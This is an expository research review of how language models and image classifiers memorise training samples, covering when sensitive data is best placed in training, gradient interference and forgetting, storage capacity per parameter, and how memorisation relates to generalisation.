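There is good evidence that larger models retain more from one exposure, at least when the models train on the same data. The evidence that they forget a smaller share is mixed, and the larger model had no advantage in the closest comparison. A direct test would repeat the OLMo 2 experiment with several model sizes and report the peak effect and the surviving share separately.

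### Where to put sensitive data

Leybzon and Kervadec's findings do not support their tentative advice to place sensitive data in the middle of training. They found that memorisation was highest early in training and at the very end, but the late spike came from how they selected sequences, and the stable early memories were probably of easy, often repeated text.

Wei and colleagues recommend the beginning of training instead, as does *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. The Hubble timing runs are the most direct evidence, because whether the models memorised the same texts depended on when the team inserted them. The calculation above shows that the middle may even be the worst choice under a falling learning rate. The exception would be a schedule that briefly lowers the learning rate to zero during training. Bergsma and colleagues found that models retain almost nothing of the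 data they see at such points, but they also learn almost nothing from it.

The last few steps of a run whose learning rate ends at zero also leave little trace of sensitive text, but they teach the model so little that there would be no reason to use the data. Placing the text there is also risky, because the best-retained point can come only slightly earlier. In one schedule that Bergsma and colleagues tested, it fell within the last tenth of training.

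The flat result from OLMo 2 need not conflict with the advice to avoid late training, because that experiment covered only the final stage, after the model had trained on four trillion tokens. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* compares data from the main training of OLMo-2 13B with data from its cooldown, the final stage, in which the learning rate falls. The cooldown data was significantly more extractable, although the model had seen it fewer times. The two stages use different mixtures of text, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a document can be safer in the main stage than in the cooldown even if its exact position within the cooldown hardly matters.

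The same study found that extraction risk can also rise after training if developers average the parameters of several models from separate cooldown runs. The merged models had losses that suggested less overfitting, yet training text was often easier to extract from them than from any of the originals. One possible reason is that averaging cancels random differences between the runs, which could otherwise lead a model to output the wrong token when two tokens are almost equally likely. Developers should therefore test the merged model itself.

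The learning rate may also partly explain a disagreement about Pythia. Its developers found that a sequence's position in training made no difference to whether the model memorised it, whereas the memorisation profiles show a recency effect. The team behind the profiles suspects that the results differ because of the different measures and statistical methods. The stopping point may matter too. The profiles stop at step 95,000 of 143,000, when a cosine schedule is still at a quarter to a third of its peak rate, so the latest batches had a fairly strong initial effect and little training after them. The model saw the last batches of the full run at much lower learning rates, which would weaken the recency effect.

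Placing a text early in training protects it only if the model does not see it again. The deduplicated Pythia models began a second pass through their data at about step 95,000, and the 1B Hubble models forgot the inserted texts only because no further copies followed. Near-copies and related text could also undo the benefit. In experiments by Borkar and colleagues, related text made forgotten email addresses extractable again. A developer relying on early placement would have to remove later copies.

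Placing a document early in training also protects only the final model. In OLMo 2, the earliest documents had the strongest effect just after insertion, so a developer who publishes intermediate checkpoints would release the models in which those documents are easiest to detect. By the end of that training stage, early documents were about as detectable as late ones, so early placement can make exact extraction less likely without hiding whether a document was in the training data.

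Wei and colleagues also recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus, which does not require knowing the schedule in advance. Nobody can yet predict how much either measure will reduce memorisation of a particular text. Biderman and colleagues' position paper lists the best time to introduce sensitive data as an open problem, and argues that repetition and recency alone do not determine what a model memorises.

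## Why some memorised samples are overwritten and others survive

On average, a model loses most of what it gains from one exposure to a sample, but some samples stay extractable until the end of training. In ordinary training, a model forgets a sample as a side effect of weight decay and updates for other text, which change parameters that its prediction of the sample depends on. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* that forgetting happens even when new data comes from the same distribution as the old, and that later updates can also improve predictions on earlier samples. Whether an update helps or harms the prediction of an earlier sample depends on how the gradients of the new and earlier samples relate.

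### How training on one sample changes the loss on another

A gradient states, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. A training step on sample B moves the parameters a short distance against B's gradient. The effect on another sample, A, is approximately

change in A's loss ≈ −learning rate × (A's gradient · B's gradient)

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. The step on B lowers A's loss if the sum is positive, raises it if the sum is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the sum is zero, which means the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles). *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) shows that the formula becomes exact if A's gradient comes from a suitable point along the step instead of the start.

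Take a model with only two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and three samples:

- loss on A = (w₁ − 1)² ÷ 2
- loss on B = (w₁ + w₂)² ÷ 2
- loss on C = (w₂ − 1)² ÷ 2

Suppose training on A has brought the parameters to (0.8, 0), where A's loss is 0.02. The model then takes one step on either B or C with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Next sample | Its gradient | New parameters | Loss on A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
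| B | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.18 |
| C | (0, −1) | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.02 |

The step on B lowers w₁, which A depends on, so A's loss becomes nine times as high. The step on C changes only w₂, so it doesn't affect the memorisation of A. Training on another copy of A after B would raise w₁ to 0.7 and cut A's loss to 0.045, reversing most of the increase.

A's gradient at the start of the step is only (−0.2, 0), because the model has nearly memorised A. With that value, the formula predicts a rise of 0.08, half the true rise of 0.16. The gradient grows to (−0.6, 0) as w₁ moves away from 1, and using its average over the step, (−0.4, 0), gives the true rise. The same problem affects any well-memorised sample, because its gradient is close to zero until the weights move away from values that fit it.

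*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) uses this principle to prevent forgetting by storing gradients from earlier tasks and restricting each new update to directions orthogonal to them. Ordinary language-model training doesn't restrict updates this way, so a memorised sample survives only if later updates happen not to overwrite it or if training on further copies restores it.

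### Splitting up the loss change in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues measured these effects in Pythia. They split the change in a sequence's loss over one training step into contributions from each sequence in the batch, from weight decay and from momentum, a running average of earlier gradients that the optimiser adds to each update. Each contribution has three factors:

contribution = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

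Sensitivity is the length of the sequence's gradient, averaged over the step. Update size is how far that part of the update moves the parameters. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two directions and ranges from −1 to 1. In the two-parameter example, the step on B has a sensitivity of 0.4, a size of 0.57 and an alignment of −0.71, so A's loss changes by −(0.4 × 0.57 × −0.71) ≈ 0.16. The step on C has an alignment of zero, so it would not change A's loss even if it were much larger.

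For each model from 160M to 6.9B parameters, the team chose 32 recited (often duplicated) sequences and 32 recollected (rare) ones. The sequences in two control groups of the same size had similar numbers of copies, but the final model could not complete them. The team left out code and repeating patterns.

Pythia's developers did not publish the optimiser's running averages, so nobody can reconstruct the real updates exactly. Eichin and colleagues instead simulated one update at each of 33 checkpoints, using 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data, and inserted the sequences they were studying. A sequence's "self-alignment" therefore describes what a copy would do at that checkpoint, whether or not the real batch contained one. These are the results for the 1B model through most of training:

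| Group | Alignment with its own copy | Alignment with other training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | negative from step 256, and falling |
| Recollected | about 0.25 | close to zero |
| Controls | about 0.18 | close to zero |

Sensitivity and update size followed similar trends in all four groups, although recited sequences had the highest sensitivity and the smallest updates.

A sequence's self-alignment is far below 1 here because AdamW, Pythia's optimiser, divides each parameter's gradient by the recent typical size of that parameter's gradients, which turns the update away from the sequence's own gradient. With plain gradient descent and small steps, self-alignment would be close to 1. If the other two factors are equal, a copy of a recited sequence lowers that sequence's loss about twice as much as a copy of a control sequence lowers the control sequence's loss.

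### Why frequent text might need repetition

Eichin and colleagues conclude that other data constantly overwrites recited sequences, so the model needs further copies to restore them. Recollected sequences lie in directions in which other updates hardly move the parameters, so a few copies are enough. In the two-parameter example, A is like a recited sequence when repeated steps on B follow it, and like a recollected sequence when only steps on C follow it.

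*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, gives a compatible explanation. A slight change to the relevant weights can destroy one memorised example, but it hardly affects the average loss over many examples, because few of them use those weights. A memorised example that is easily destroyed can therefore still survive, as long as later training rarely changes those weights.

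However, other training data may push up the loss on recited sequences partly because those sequences are repeated. Suppose 100 copies of a sequence appear between two checkpoints and each lowers its loss by 0.01. If the loss is the same at both checkpoints, the rest of training must have raised it by 1 in total. For a sequence that had no copies in that period and whose loss also stayed the same, the rest of training must have had no net effect. Negative alignment with other data is therefore expected for any text that repetition keeps at a lower loss than the other data would support, and does not show that the text was unusually vulnerable to begin with.

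The 1B Hubble models forgot their inserted texts once the insertions stopped, which independently supports the need for continued copies. The idea that rare memories occupy protected directions has less support. The unmemorised controls are also nearly neutral to other data, so neutrality cannot distinguish memorised rare text from them. The recollected group contains only sequences that the final model could complete, so it excludes any rare sequences that the model learned and then lost. When Banaei and colleagues inserted documents once without selecting survivors, the early ones lost about four-fifths of their peak effect.

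Near-copies could also produce an alignment close to zero. If the other data contains variants of a rare sequence, training on them lowers the loss on that sequence and offsets the effect of text that raises it. The sequence would then seem to avoid interference, although its survival depends on the model regularly training on the variants.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, also doubt that rare memorised text is a separate kind. They trained small image-recognition networks to classify sequences from Pythia's attention patterns, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. When the groups were recitation, reconstruction, recollection and unmemorised text, the networks did worst on recollection, the group for rare memorised text, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 64.7%. When the groups were guessed text (memorised text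 whose continuation is largely determined by the prompt), recalled text (all other memorised text) and unmemorised text, every group scored at least 89.0%.

Three groups are easier to tell apart than four, but the three-group division still did better after an adjustment for this. The result suggests that the model processes frequent and rare memorised text in similar ways. These networks did not analyse the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, so a difference there is still possible.

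*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) links memorisation to directions uncorrelated with the main signal in the data, but notes that no theory yet covers the word-for-word memorisation of sequences in large language models.

### What changes with model size

In larger Pythia models, other data and weight decay push less strongly against memorised sequences in the layers nearest the input. In the largest models tested, weight decay slightly helps memorised sequences on average. Eichin and colleagues propose that this is why Tirumala and colleagues found less forgetting in larger models.

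Experiments on image classifiers gave similar results. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained small networks on a series of tasks and measured how much accuracy the networks lost on earlier tasks. Widening a two-layer network from 32 to 2,048 units per layer reduced the average accuracy loss from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. The gradients of different tasks also became closer to perpendicular. Adding layers did not reduce forgetting and sometimes increased it. Larger Pythia models are generally both wider and deeper, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of width and depth.

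Weaker alignment does not by itself mean less forgetting, because sensitivity and update size may also change with model size. Some of the weakening may be geometric, since the typical cosine between two random directions is about 1 ÷ √d, where d is the number of parameters. That makes it 6.6 times smaller for a 6.9B model than for a 160M model. To compare forgetting across sizes, the team would need to report the change in loss itself, as a share of what each model had learned.

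Eichin and colleagues disagree with Tirumala and colleagues about whether larger models memorise faster. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer passes through WikiText-103 to predict 90% of the training tokens correctly, even at the same learning rate. Among models that fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text, however, smaller ones reached low accuracy thresholds faster, and larger ones were faster only for thresholds above about 60 to 70%.

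Eichin and colleagues say that their results contradict this, but they sampled different sequences for each model, from that model's own list of memorised text. Larger models also memorise harder sequences, which may take longer to memorise. Suppose a small model memorises its easy sequences at step 10,000. A large model memorises the same ones at step 8,000, but half of its sample is harder text that it memorises at step 30,000. Its average is step 19,000, so it looks slower even though it was faster on every sequence that both models memorised. Settling the disagreement would require testing all the models on the same sequences with the same measure.

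### Predicting memorisation early in training

If these quantities explain memorisation, they should help predict it. Eichin and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to separate the 64 memorised sequences from the 64 controls, using measurements from one checkpoint at a time. They tested it on held-out sequences.

| Model at step 10,000 | Loss alone | Loss and decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 84.4% | 90.6% |
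| Pythia 6.9B | 77.3% | 88.3% |

The decomposition alone reached 75.0% for the 1B model. Loss is less informative in larger models because they also predict the control sequences well. In the combined classifier for the 1B model, self-alignment added little beyond loss. Sensitivity and the alignment with other data and weight decay added the most, which is consistent with the idea that loss alone does not capture how vulnerable a sequence is to forgetting.

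The test has only 128 examples, so an increase from 84.4% to 90.6% means eight more correct answers, and the increase for the 6.9B model means 14. Some of the accuracy reflects the type of text, since the 1B classifiers scored 67 to 69% in the first 256 steps, before the model could have memorised much. By step 10,000 the 1B model could predict most tokens of the memorised sequences, so the classifier is partly detecting memorisation that has already happened.

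The equal group sizes also make the task easier than it would be in practice. If 1% of sequences were memorised and the classifier were right 90.6% of the time on both groups, only about 9% of the sequences it flagged would be memorised. Computing these measurements for the whole training set would take too much computation, and the team suggests looking for substitutes that need less.

The simulated updates are another source of uncertainty. The team estimated the missing scaling factors from 256 sequences, with an expected error of roughly 4 to 10%, which seems acceptable. Omitting momentum is more serious because, with Pythia's settings, earlier batches have 90% of the weight in the running average behind each update, so the simulation leaves out much of the real movement. Most of that movement comes from similar data, so the broad pattern may hold, but nobody has checked. *A Step Towards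 Forgetting* (2026) includes stored momentum when it measures how an update affects earlier learning. Saving the optimiser's state with each checkpoint would make the same measurement possible for language models like Pythia.

### Memories in rarely active neurons

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, prove a related result for a simplified model. It has one trainable layer, which turns neuron activations into a score for each possible next token. The model trains on one repeated sequence and many others, none of which has the same next token as the repeated one. After m steps on other sequences, the memorised token's score has fallen by at least

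learning rate × m × overlap × c

Overlap is the smallest inner product between the repeated sequence's activations and those of any other sequence, and c is the lowest probability the model can give a token. Each training step on another sequence raises the score of that sequence's next token and lowers the scores of all other tokens. Because the sequences share neurons, the step also shifts the token scores for the memorised sequence in the same direction.

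The overlap in activations is one part of gradient alignment. In a layer like this, the inner product of two gradients equals that overlap multiplied by the overlap in prediction errors. Training on one sequence usually interferes with the memorisation of others that have similar activations but different next tokens, and it reinforces the memorisation of near-copies with the same next token. It has no effect on sequences that activate different neurons.

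A second theorem considers neurons that only a fraction p of the other sequences activate. If overlap and c are constant, the memorised token's score from these neurons is roughly

learning rate × [copies × (1 − c) − other sequences × p × overlap × c]

With a learning rate of 0.1, 100 copies, 10,000 other sequences, an overlap of 0.5 and c = 0.01, neurons that are always active contribute a score of 4.9. Neurons active on 30% of the other sequences contribute 8.4, because fewer updates interfere with them.

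The published bound for the rarely active neurons uses the smallest overlap where it should use the largest, so it strictly holds only when all overlaps are equal. Both theorems also concern a token's raw score, but a token whose score falls can still rank first if the competing scores fall too. The theorems describe a plausible mechanism but do not predict when a language model will stop reproducing a text.

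Ghosal and colleagues also tested the idea by training models in which each sequence always activates the same small subset of a reserved pool of neurons. They followed one sequence that appeared every 40 steps. Late in training, the sequence's loss swung widely in an ordinary model as the model forgot and relearned it. With the reserved neurons, the loss swung less and stayed lower. As the theory predicts, isolation broke down when each sequence activated 70% of the pool instead of 30%. These experiments assigned neurons to sequences by design, so they do not show that the rare sequences Pythia retains are stored in rarely active neurons.

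### Which layers hold memorised samples

Eichin and colleagues found the highest sensitivity and self-alignment in the lower layers. Other data and weight decay also pushed most strongly against recited sequences in these layers, especially the first four. Interference there is plausible because every text passes through these layers, and any change in them affects all later processing.

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found that memorised paragraphs have larger gradients than other text in the model's lower layers, although many parts of the model contribute to memorisation. Several of their methods identified the same low-layer attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. They found that this head is especially active at distinctive words, such as "Washington", that help identify a paragraph.

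Dentan and colleagues argue that this result depends on the type of text. In their study, attention in the lower layers distinguished guessed sequences, and attention in the highest layers distinguished recalled ones. They found that 54% of the samples in the earlier study were code, which a model can often continue from its syntax. But Eichin and colleagues excluded code and still found the strongest effects in the lower layers, so code cannot be the whole explanation.

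The studies also measure different things. Gradients show where changing the parameters would affect a memory most, while attention patterns show where the model processes types of text differently. Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers prepare the memorised content and later layers turn it into output. In their tests, the probability of the correct token rose slowly through the early layers and sharply in the later ones. But the same happened for unmemorised text, so the late rise mainly reflects how these models produce any output.

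Gradients may also identify the wrong layers. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, trained language models on classification tasks in which some labels were wrong, and in one test allowed only two layers to learn the wrong labels. The layer with the largest gradient was one of those two only slightly more than 60% of the time, and for Pythia, choosing layers by gradient barely beat guessing. Swapping layers between models trained with and without the wrong labels identified those layers much more reliably. When all layers could learn, replacing any single one usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation. Early layers mattered more overall, but memorisation built up gradually across the network. Memorising wrong labels is different from memorising passages of text, so the pattern may not be exactly the same for text.

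Eichin and colleagues checked their results by setting parameters to zero. In the 1B model, they zeroed the 0.002% of parameters that had contributed most to memorisation, not counting the input embeddings. The model could then complete almost none of the memorised sequences, while its loss on control text rose by less than 0.1 per token. A rise of 0.1 per token would make a 32-token continuation about 25 times less likely, so general damage could account for some of the failures.

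Removing a single attention head in the first layer left only six of the 64 memorised sequences extractable, but raised the control loss by about 0.25 per token. The same search found no such head in models of 1.4B parameters or more, where memorisation probably relies on several components.

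## Whether memorising samples helps or harms generalisation

Researchers often describe a trade-off between memorisation and generalisation. The phrase covers three different claims:

- Memorised samples and general patterns compete for the limited amount of information that a model's parameters can store.
- Once a model has learned a pattern, it no longer needs to store individual samples that follow the pattern.
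- A model has to memorise rare samples to do well on rare cases in new data.

Memorising a sample harms generalisation only if the competition for storage is real and the model is short of space. All three claims can be true at once, because they may apply to different samples. For a single sample, they predict different changes as models grow:

| Claim | What should happen to the sample in a larger model |
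|---|---|
| Samples and patterns compete for storage | The larger model has more room, so it should be more likely to memorise the sample, at less cost to its other abilities. |
| Patterns replace stored samples | The sample's Feldman score should fall. The model should still reproduce the sample if the pattern predicts it, but may stop if the pattern predicts something else. |
| Rare samples need memorising | The Feldman score of a rare sample should stay high until the model can predict it from other data. Removing the sample should lower accuracy on similar new cases. |

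### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated storage capacity by training small GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens. Random text has no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. They measured memorisation as a saving in bits:

bits memorised = bits needed to encode the text without the model − bits needed with it

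Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so encoding it takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half reduces this to 64 bits, so it has memorised 640 bits.

As the dataset grew, the total number of memorised bits rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Beyond that point, a model trained on more data memorises less of each sample on average. A model with one million parameters can store about 3.6 million bits, enough for 5,100 complete sequences. If it trains on 50,000 sequences, it can store an average of 72 bits of each.

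To measure memorisation of real text, Morris and colleagues subtracted what a reference model could already predict. Memorisation per sample again fell as the dataset grew. Loss on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that when a model can no longer store samples separately, it has to share information between them, which leads to generalisation. This explanation fits the curves, but they did not test it directly. They compared separately trained models with different amounts of data, so the result does not show that any one model memorises first and generalises later.

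Later work suggests that the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is not universal. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used the same method on small transformers that learned random answers to short questions, and found 0.785 bits per parameter.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity is proportional to size. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts for up to 40,000 passes, and tuned the training settings extensively. The number of facts a model could learn perfectly grew exponentially with its width, while the number of parameters in the layer grows only with the square of the width. They attribute earlier, lower estimates to short training and limited tuning.

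This result excludes the embedding table, which holds a separate set of parameters for every token. The vocabulary grew with the number of facts. If it grew in proportion, both the table's size and the information in the facts would be roughly proportional to N log N for N facts. The number of bits per parameter could then stay roughly constant with the table included. In any case, total capacity cannot grow exponentially with the total number of parameters, because each parameter has a fixed number of bits.

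Training time matters more for models like Pythia. Basareh and colleagues cite an earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only one after 100. In one of Morris and colleagues' tests, memorisation of the two largest datasets reached only about 82% and 55% of the plateau, even after roughly 500 and 250 passes. Pythia models trained on their data only once or twice, so 3.6 bits per parameter is probably too high an estimate for them.

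### Whether memorised samples crowd out patterns

At 3.6 bits per parameter, Pythia 12B could store 43 billion bits, or 0.14 bits per training token. That is far too little to memorise most of its training text, but the text it can reproduce exactly may use only a small part of this capacity.

The 12B model memorised about 2.4 million of the 64-token openings that Biderman and colleagues tested. If the rest of each 2,048-token sequence is equally memorable, the total is about 76 million passages. Assuming 3 bits per token, their 32-token continuations would take up roughly 7.3 billion bits, or 17% of the model's capacity. The true figure should be much lower, because copies can share storage and memorised text is often predictable. The same calculation for the 70M model gives six times its entire capacity, which is impossible. If the estimate for the 12B model is too high by the same factor,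 its memorised passages take up less than 3% of its capacity, although it memorises more rare text than the 70M model does, and rare text takes more bits to store.

Memorised data does compete for space when a model is full. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes models trained on the same facts in two formats, biographies and question-and-answer pairs, covering enough people to fill the models' capacity. The two formats competed for space, and the less ambiguous one received more. However, this competition was between two sets of memorised facts, not between facts and general patterns.

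When a model has spare capacity, memorising more may do little harm to generalisation. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) changed the training objective to make models memorise more, across six architectures and five benchmarks. Accuracy rose steadily on training examples and stayed stable on unseen ones. The change had a stronger effect on larger models.

If samples compete for storage, each one might be expected to take longer to memorise when there are more of them. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that the opposite can happen. They gave CIFAR-10 images random labels and trained a wide network on between 3,125 and 50,000 of them. The number of passes needed to get 95% of the labels right closely followed

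passes = a + b ÷ n

where n is the number of images. For random labels, a was 34.7 and b was roughly 75,000, so the number of passes fell from about 59 for the smallest set to 36 for the largest. The same happened when they replaced the images with random pixels, so the images did not have to share any visual structure.

Attri and Guth do not know the cause. One possibility is that the network may need several hundred updates before it can memorise efficiently, which take fewer passes through a larger dataset. The formula above comes from runs with a constant batch size, in which a larger dataset gives more updates per pass. If each batch contained 128 images, as in their other experiment, the b term amounts to about 590 updates regardless of dataset size. It was also nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels. This initial period cannot be the whole explanation, because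 the number of passes for random labels also fell when batch size and learning rate grew with the dataset.

The result does not rule out competition for storage, since larger sets of random labels still required wider networks. Song and Ye found that memorisation slows sharply as a dataset takes up more of a model's capacity. Their fitted curve predicts that memorisation takes about 37 passes through the data when random answers fill 10% of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. The labels of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images contain about 166,000 bits, probably a small part of what Attri and Guth's wide network could store.

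### When a pattern can replace a stored sample

Morris and colleagues found some support for the idea that learning general patterns makes storing individual samples unnecessary. Their models could complete every training sequence when trained on small sets of deduplicated text. As the sets grew, the share they could complete fell until it almost matched the share for unseen text. At that point, general prediction could account for essentially all successful completions.

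Song and Ye studied whether transformers memorise samples or learn a rule. They trained models on half of all the division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed prime. Some small models learned the rule without first memorising the training answers, even though their estimated capacity was enough to store them all. Larger models memorised the answers first and learned the rule later, a delay known as grokking.

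Song and Ye attribute this delay to competition between memorisation and rule learning. They measured how long each model took to memorise an equivalent set of random answers and how long it took to learn the rule. As models grew, memorisation sped up more than rule learning did, and the delay appeared at roughly, though not exactly, the size where memorisation became faster. A larger model may therefore be more likely to memorise a sample at first, even when a simple rule would make storing it unnecessary. These were tiny models trained with many passes over one task, so the sizes at which this happens do not carry over to language models.

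Learning new patterns might also make a model forget samples it had memorised. In *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights*, the first version of the paper that reports the "newly forgotten" rates, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) suggest that larger models may discard memories that conflict with newly developed inductive biases. They compare this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task makes a model forget how to do an old one.

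Learning a general pattern can conflict with memorising a sample. Suppose a training text contains the misprinted list "1, 2, 3, 4, 6". A small model might memorise the misprint, while a larger one that has learned to count continues with 5 after 4. But a pattern that predicts the sample correctly would not cause this conflict, since the model could still reproduce the text.

Zhang and colleagues do not show that such conflicts cause the losses they count. They did not check whether the lost samples break a pattern, or whether the larger model's wrong output follows one. The larger model may also never have memorised the lost samples, which is possible in any comparison across sizes.

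Experimenters could test this explanation directly by starting with samples that several small models memorise and several large ones do not. They would look for earlier checkpoints where the large models could complete these samples, then compare the large models' later errors with what the supposed pattern predicts. If most of these errors came from near-ties between unrelated tokens, the explanation would fail.

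### Memorisation and early grammatical ability

Eichin and colleagues conclude that much memorisation happens while a model is developing basic linguistic ability, or even before. They compared memorisation in Pythia with performance on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. BLiMP performance first plateaued at around step 10,000, by which point the 1B model could already predict more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences. This suggests that a model does not have to learn general patterns before it can memorise.

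The 80% figure partly reflects general ability, because the model also ranked the correct token first at a little over 40% of positions in the control sequences. A plateau on BLiMP does not mean that generalisation is complete. The result is still evidence against a strict sequence in which a model first learns the language and then memorises exceptions.

It also does not fit the reverse sequence, in which a model fills its capacity with samples before it learns anything general. At 3 bits per token, the data from about the first 570 training steps would contain more information than the 1B model could store at 3.6 bits per parameter. Pythia's data therefore exceeds the model's capacity almost from the start, while the small models in Morris and colleagues' experiments could sometimes store their whole dataset.

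### Why rare samples may need memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a classifier may have to memorise even useless labels to come close to the best possible accuracy. The argument has five premises:

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles, and many of these are rare.
2. The learner does not know in advance how common each subpopulation is, and often cannot label one correctly until it has seen an example.
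3. In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/n contribute exactly one example. Together they make up a substantial share of new data.
4. Fitting that one example improves predictions for the rest of its subpopulation.
5. From one example, the learner cannot tell whether the subpopulation has a frequency of about 1/n or is so rare that memorising the example has almost no benefit.

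A learner that wants the benefit of the useful examples therefore has to memorise the useless ones as well. In the simplest version of the argument, the cost of not doing so is

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of single examples labelled wrongly

where τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has contributed exactly one example.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples. A tenth of all data comes from 100 subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 each, and another tenth comes from 10,000 subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 each. On average, about 37 of the more common subpopulations and 99 of the rarer ones contribute exactly one example each. The learner cannot tell which of these 136 examples come from the more common subpopulations. Ignoring all 136 would lower accuracy by up to 3.8 percentage points, with 3.7 of those points due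 to the 37 more common subpopulations.

Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are each the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that fits none of them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

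The argument applies only to samples whose labels the learner cannot predict from other data. It justifies memorising a wrong label only when that label is still the learner's best guess. If the training set contains many correctly labelled examples of the same subpopulation, memorising a mislabelled one is unnecessary and can do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also warns that memorising errors may reduce performance when many labels are wrong.

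Memorising rare features can also help a model handle new combinations of them. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) prove this for a linear model in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* and test it on networks that add up the values of three images. Some symbols in the images appeared only once in training. Networks that memorised the training data and processed each image separately could handle new combinations of two such symbols. Networks performed much worse if strong weight decay prevented memorisation or if they processed all three images as one.

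### What happens when memorised images are removed

Feldman and Zhang tested the long-tail argument by looking for memorised training images that improve predictions on particular test images. They defined a training image's influence on a test image as the increase in accuracy on the test image when the training image is included in training. On CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a Feldman score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15. The pairs contained 888 different test images, 774 of which depended strongly on just one training image.

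They then removed the training images in these pairs and trained 100 new networks:

| Trained on | Accuracy on all test images | Accuracy on the 888 influenced images |
|---|---|---|
| All training images | 76.06% | 72.14% |
| All except the influential ones | 73.52% | 45.38% |

The 888 test images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The long-tail argument predicts this concentration, since each memorised image should help mainly with a few similar ones.

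Removing every ImageNet training image with a memorisation score of at least 0.3, about 32% of the training set, lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6 points. Memorised images therefore help accuracy more than average ones, but not by much.

Duplicates account for part of the CIFAR-100 effect. Almost all pairs with an influence above 0.4 were near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. But more than 80% of the influences were below that level, usually between images that were similar without coming from the same set.

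Most memorised images had no detectable benefit of this kind. CIFAR-100 has 18,099 training images with scores above 0.25, and at most 1,015 of them, under 6%, appear in the influential pairs. Some of the others may have had smaller effects, or belonged to subpopulations missing from the 10,000 test images. Under the long-tail argument, many memorised images are expected to be useless, so the low share does not contradict it. Removing an image takes away everything the network could learn from it, so the experiment cannot show whether another training method could gain the same benefit with less memorisation.

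There is also evidence from language tasks, mostly classification. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes the first systematic test of the theory on language tasks, and later work cites its results as support. Neither the theory nor these experiments show that a language model must reproduce passages word for word to generalise. A model might need to remember a rare fact but not the exact sentence that stated it.

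### How distillation reduces memorisation and improves accuracy

Lukasik and colleagues found a case in which memorisation falls while accuracy on new images rises. In distillation, a small "student" network learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each class, instead of from the dataset's labels. With a 110-layer teacher, a 32-layer student changed as follows on CIFAR-100:

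| Training of the 32-layer network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the dataset's labels | 98% | 69% | 29 points |
| On the teacher's probabilities | 95% | 73% | 22 points |

The gap between training and test accuracy is close to the average Feldman score. It narrowed by seven points, four of which came from higher accuracy on new images. Much of the fall in memorisation therefore comes from models predicting samples better without training on them, rather than fitting them less well.

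Of the images on which distillation reduced memorisation, 97.2% had memorisation scores that increase with network size, compared with 17.5% of all images. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that reducing memorisation of these images, which are often mislabelled or ambiguous, frees capacity for easier ones.

This is compatible with the long-tail argument because the two results mostly concern different samples. Memorising the only picture of a rare kind of bird helps a network classify other pictures of that kind, whereas memorising that one ordinary forest has the label "willow tree" helps very little and may lead to errors on other forests. The teacher can give some probability to both "forest" and "willow tree", so the student does not have to treat the questionable label as certain. The teacher's probabilities also indicate how similar the classes are, which the original labels do not. The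 student's higher accuracy therefore does not show that a network trained on the labels alone would improve if it memorised less.

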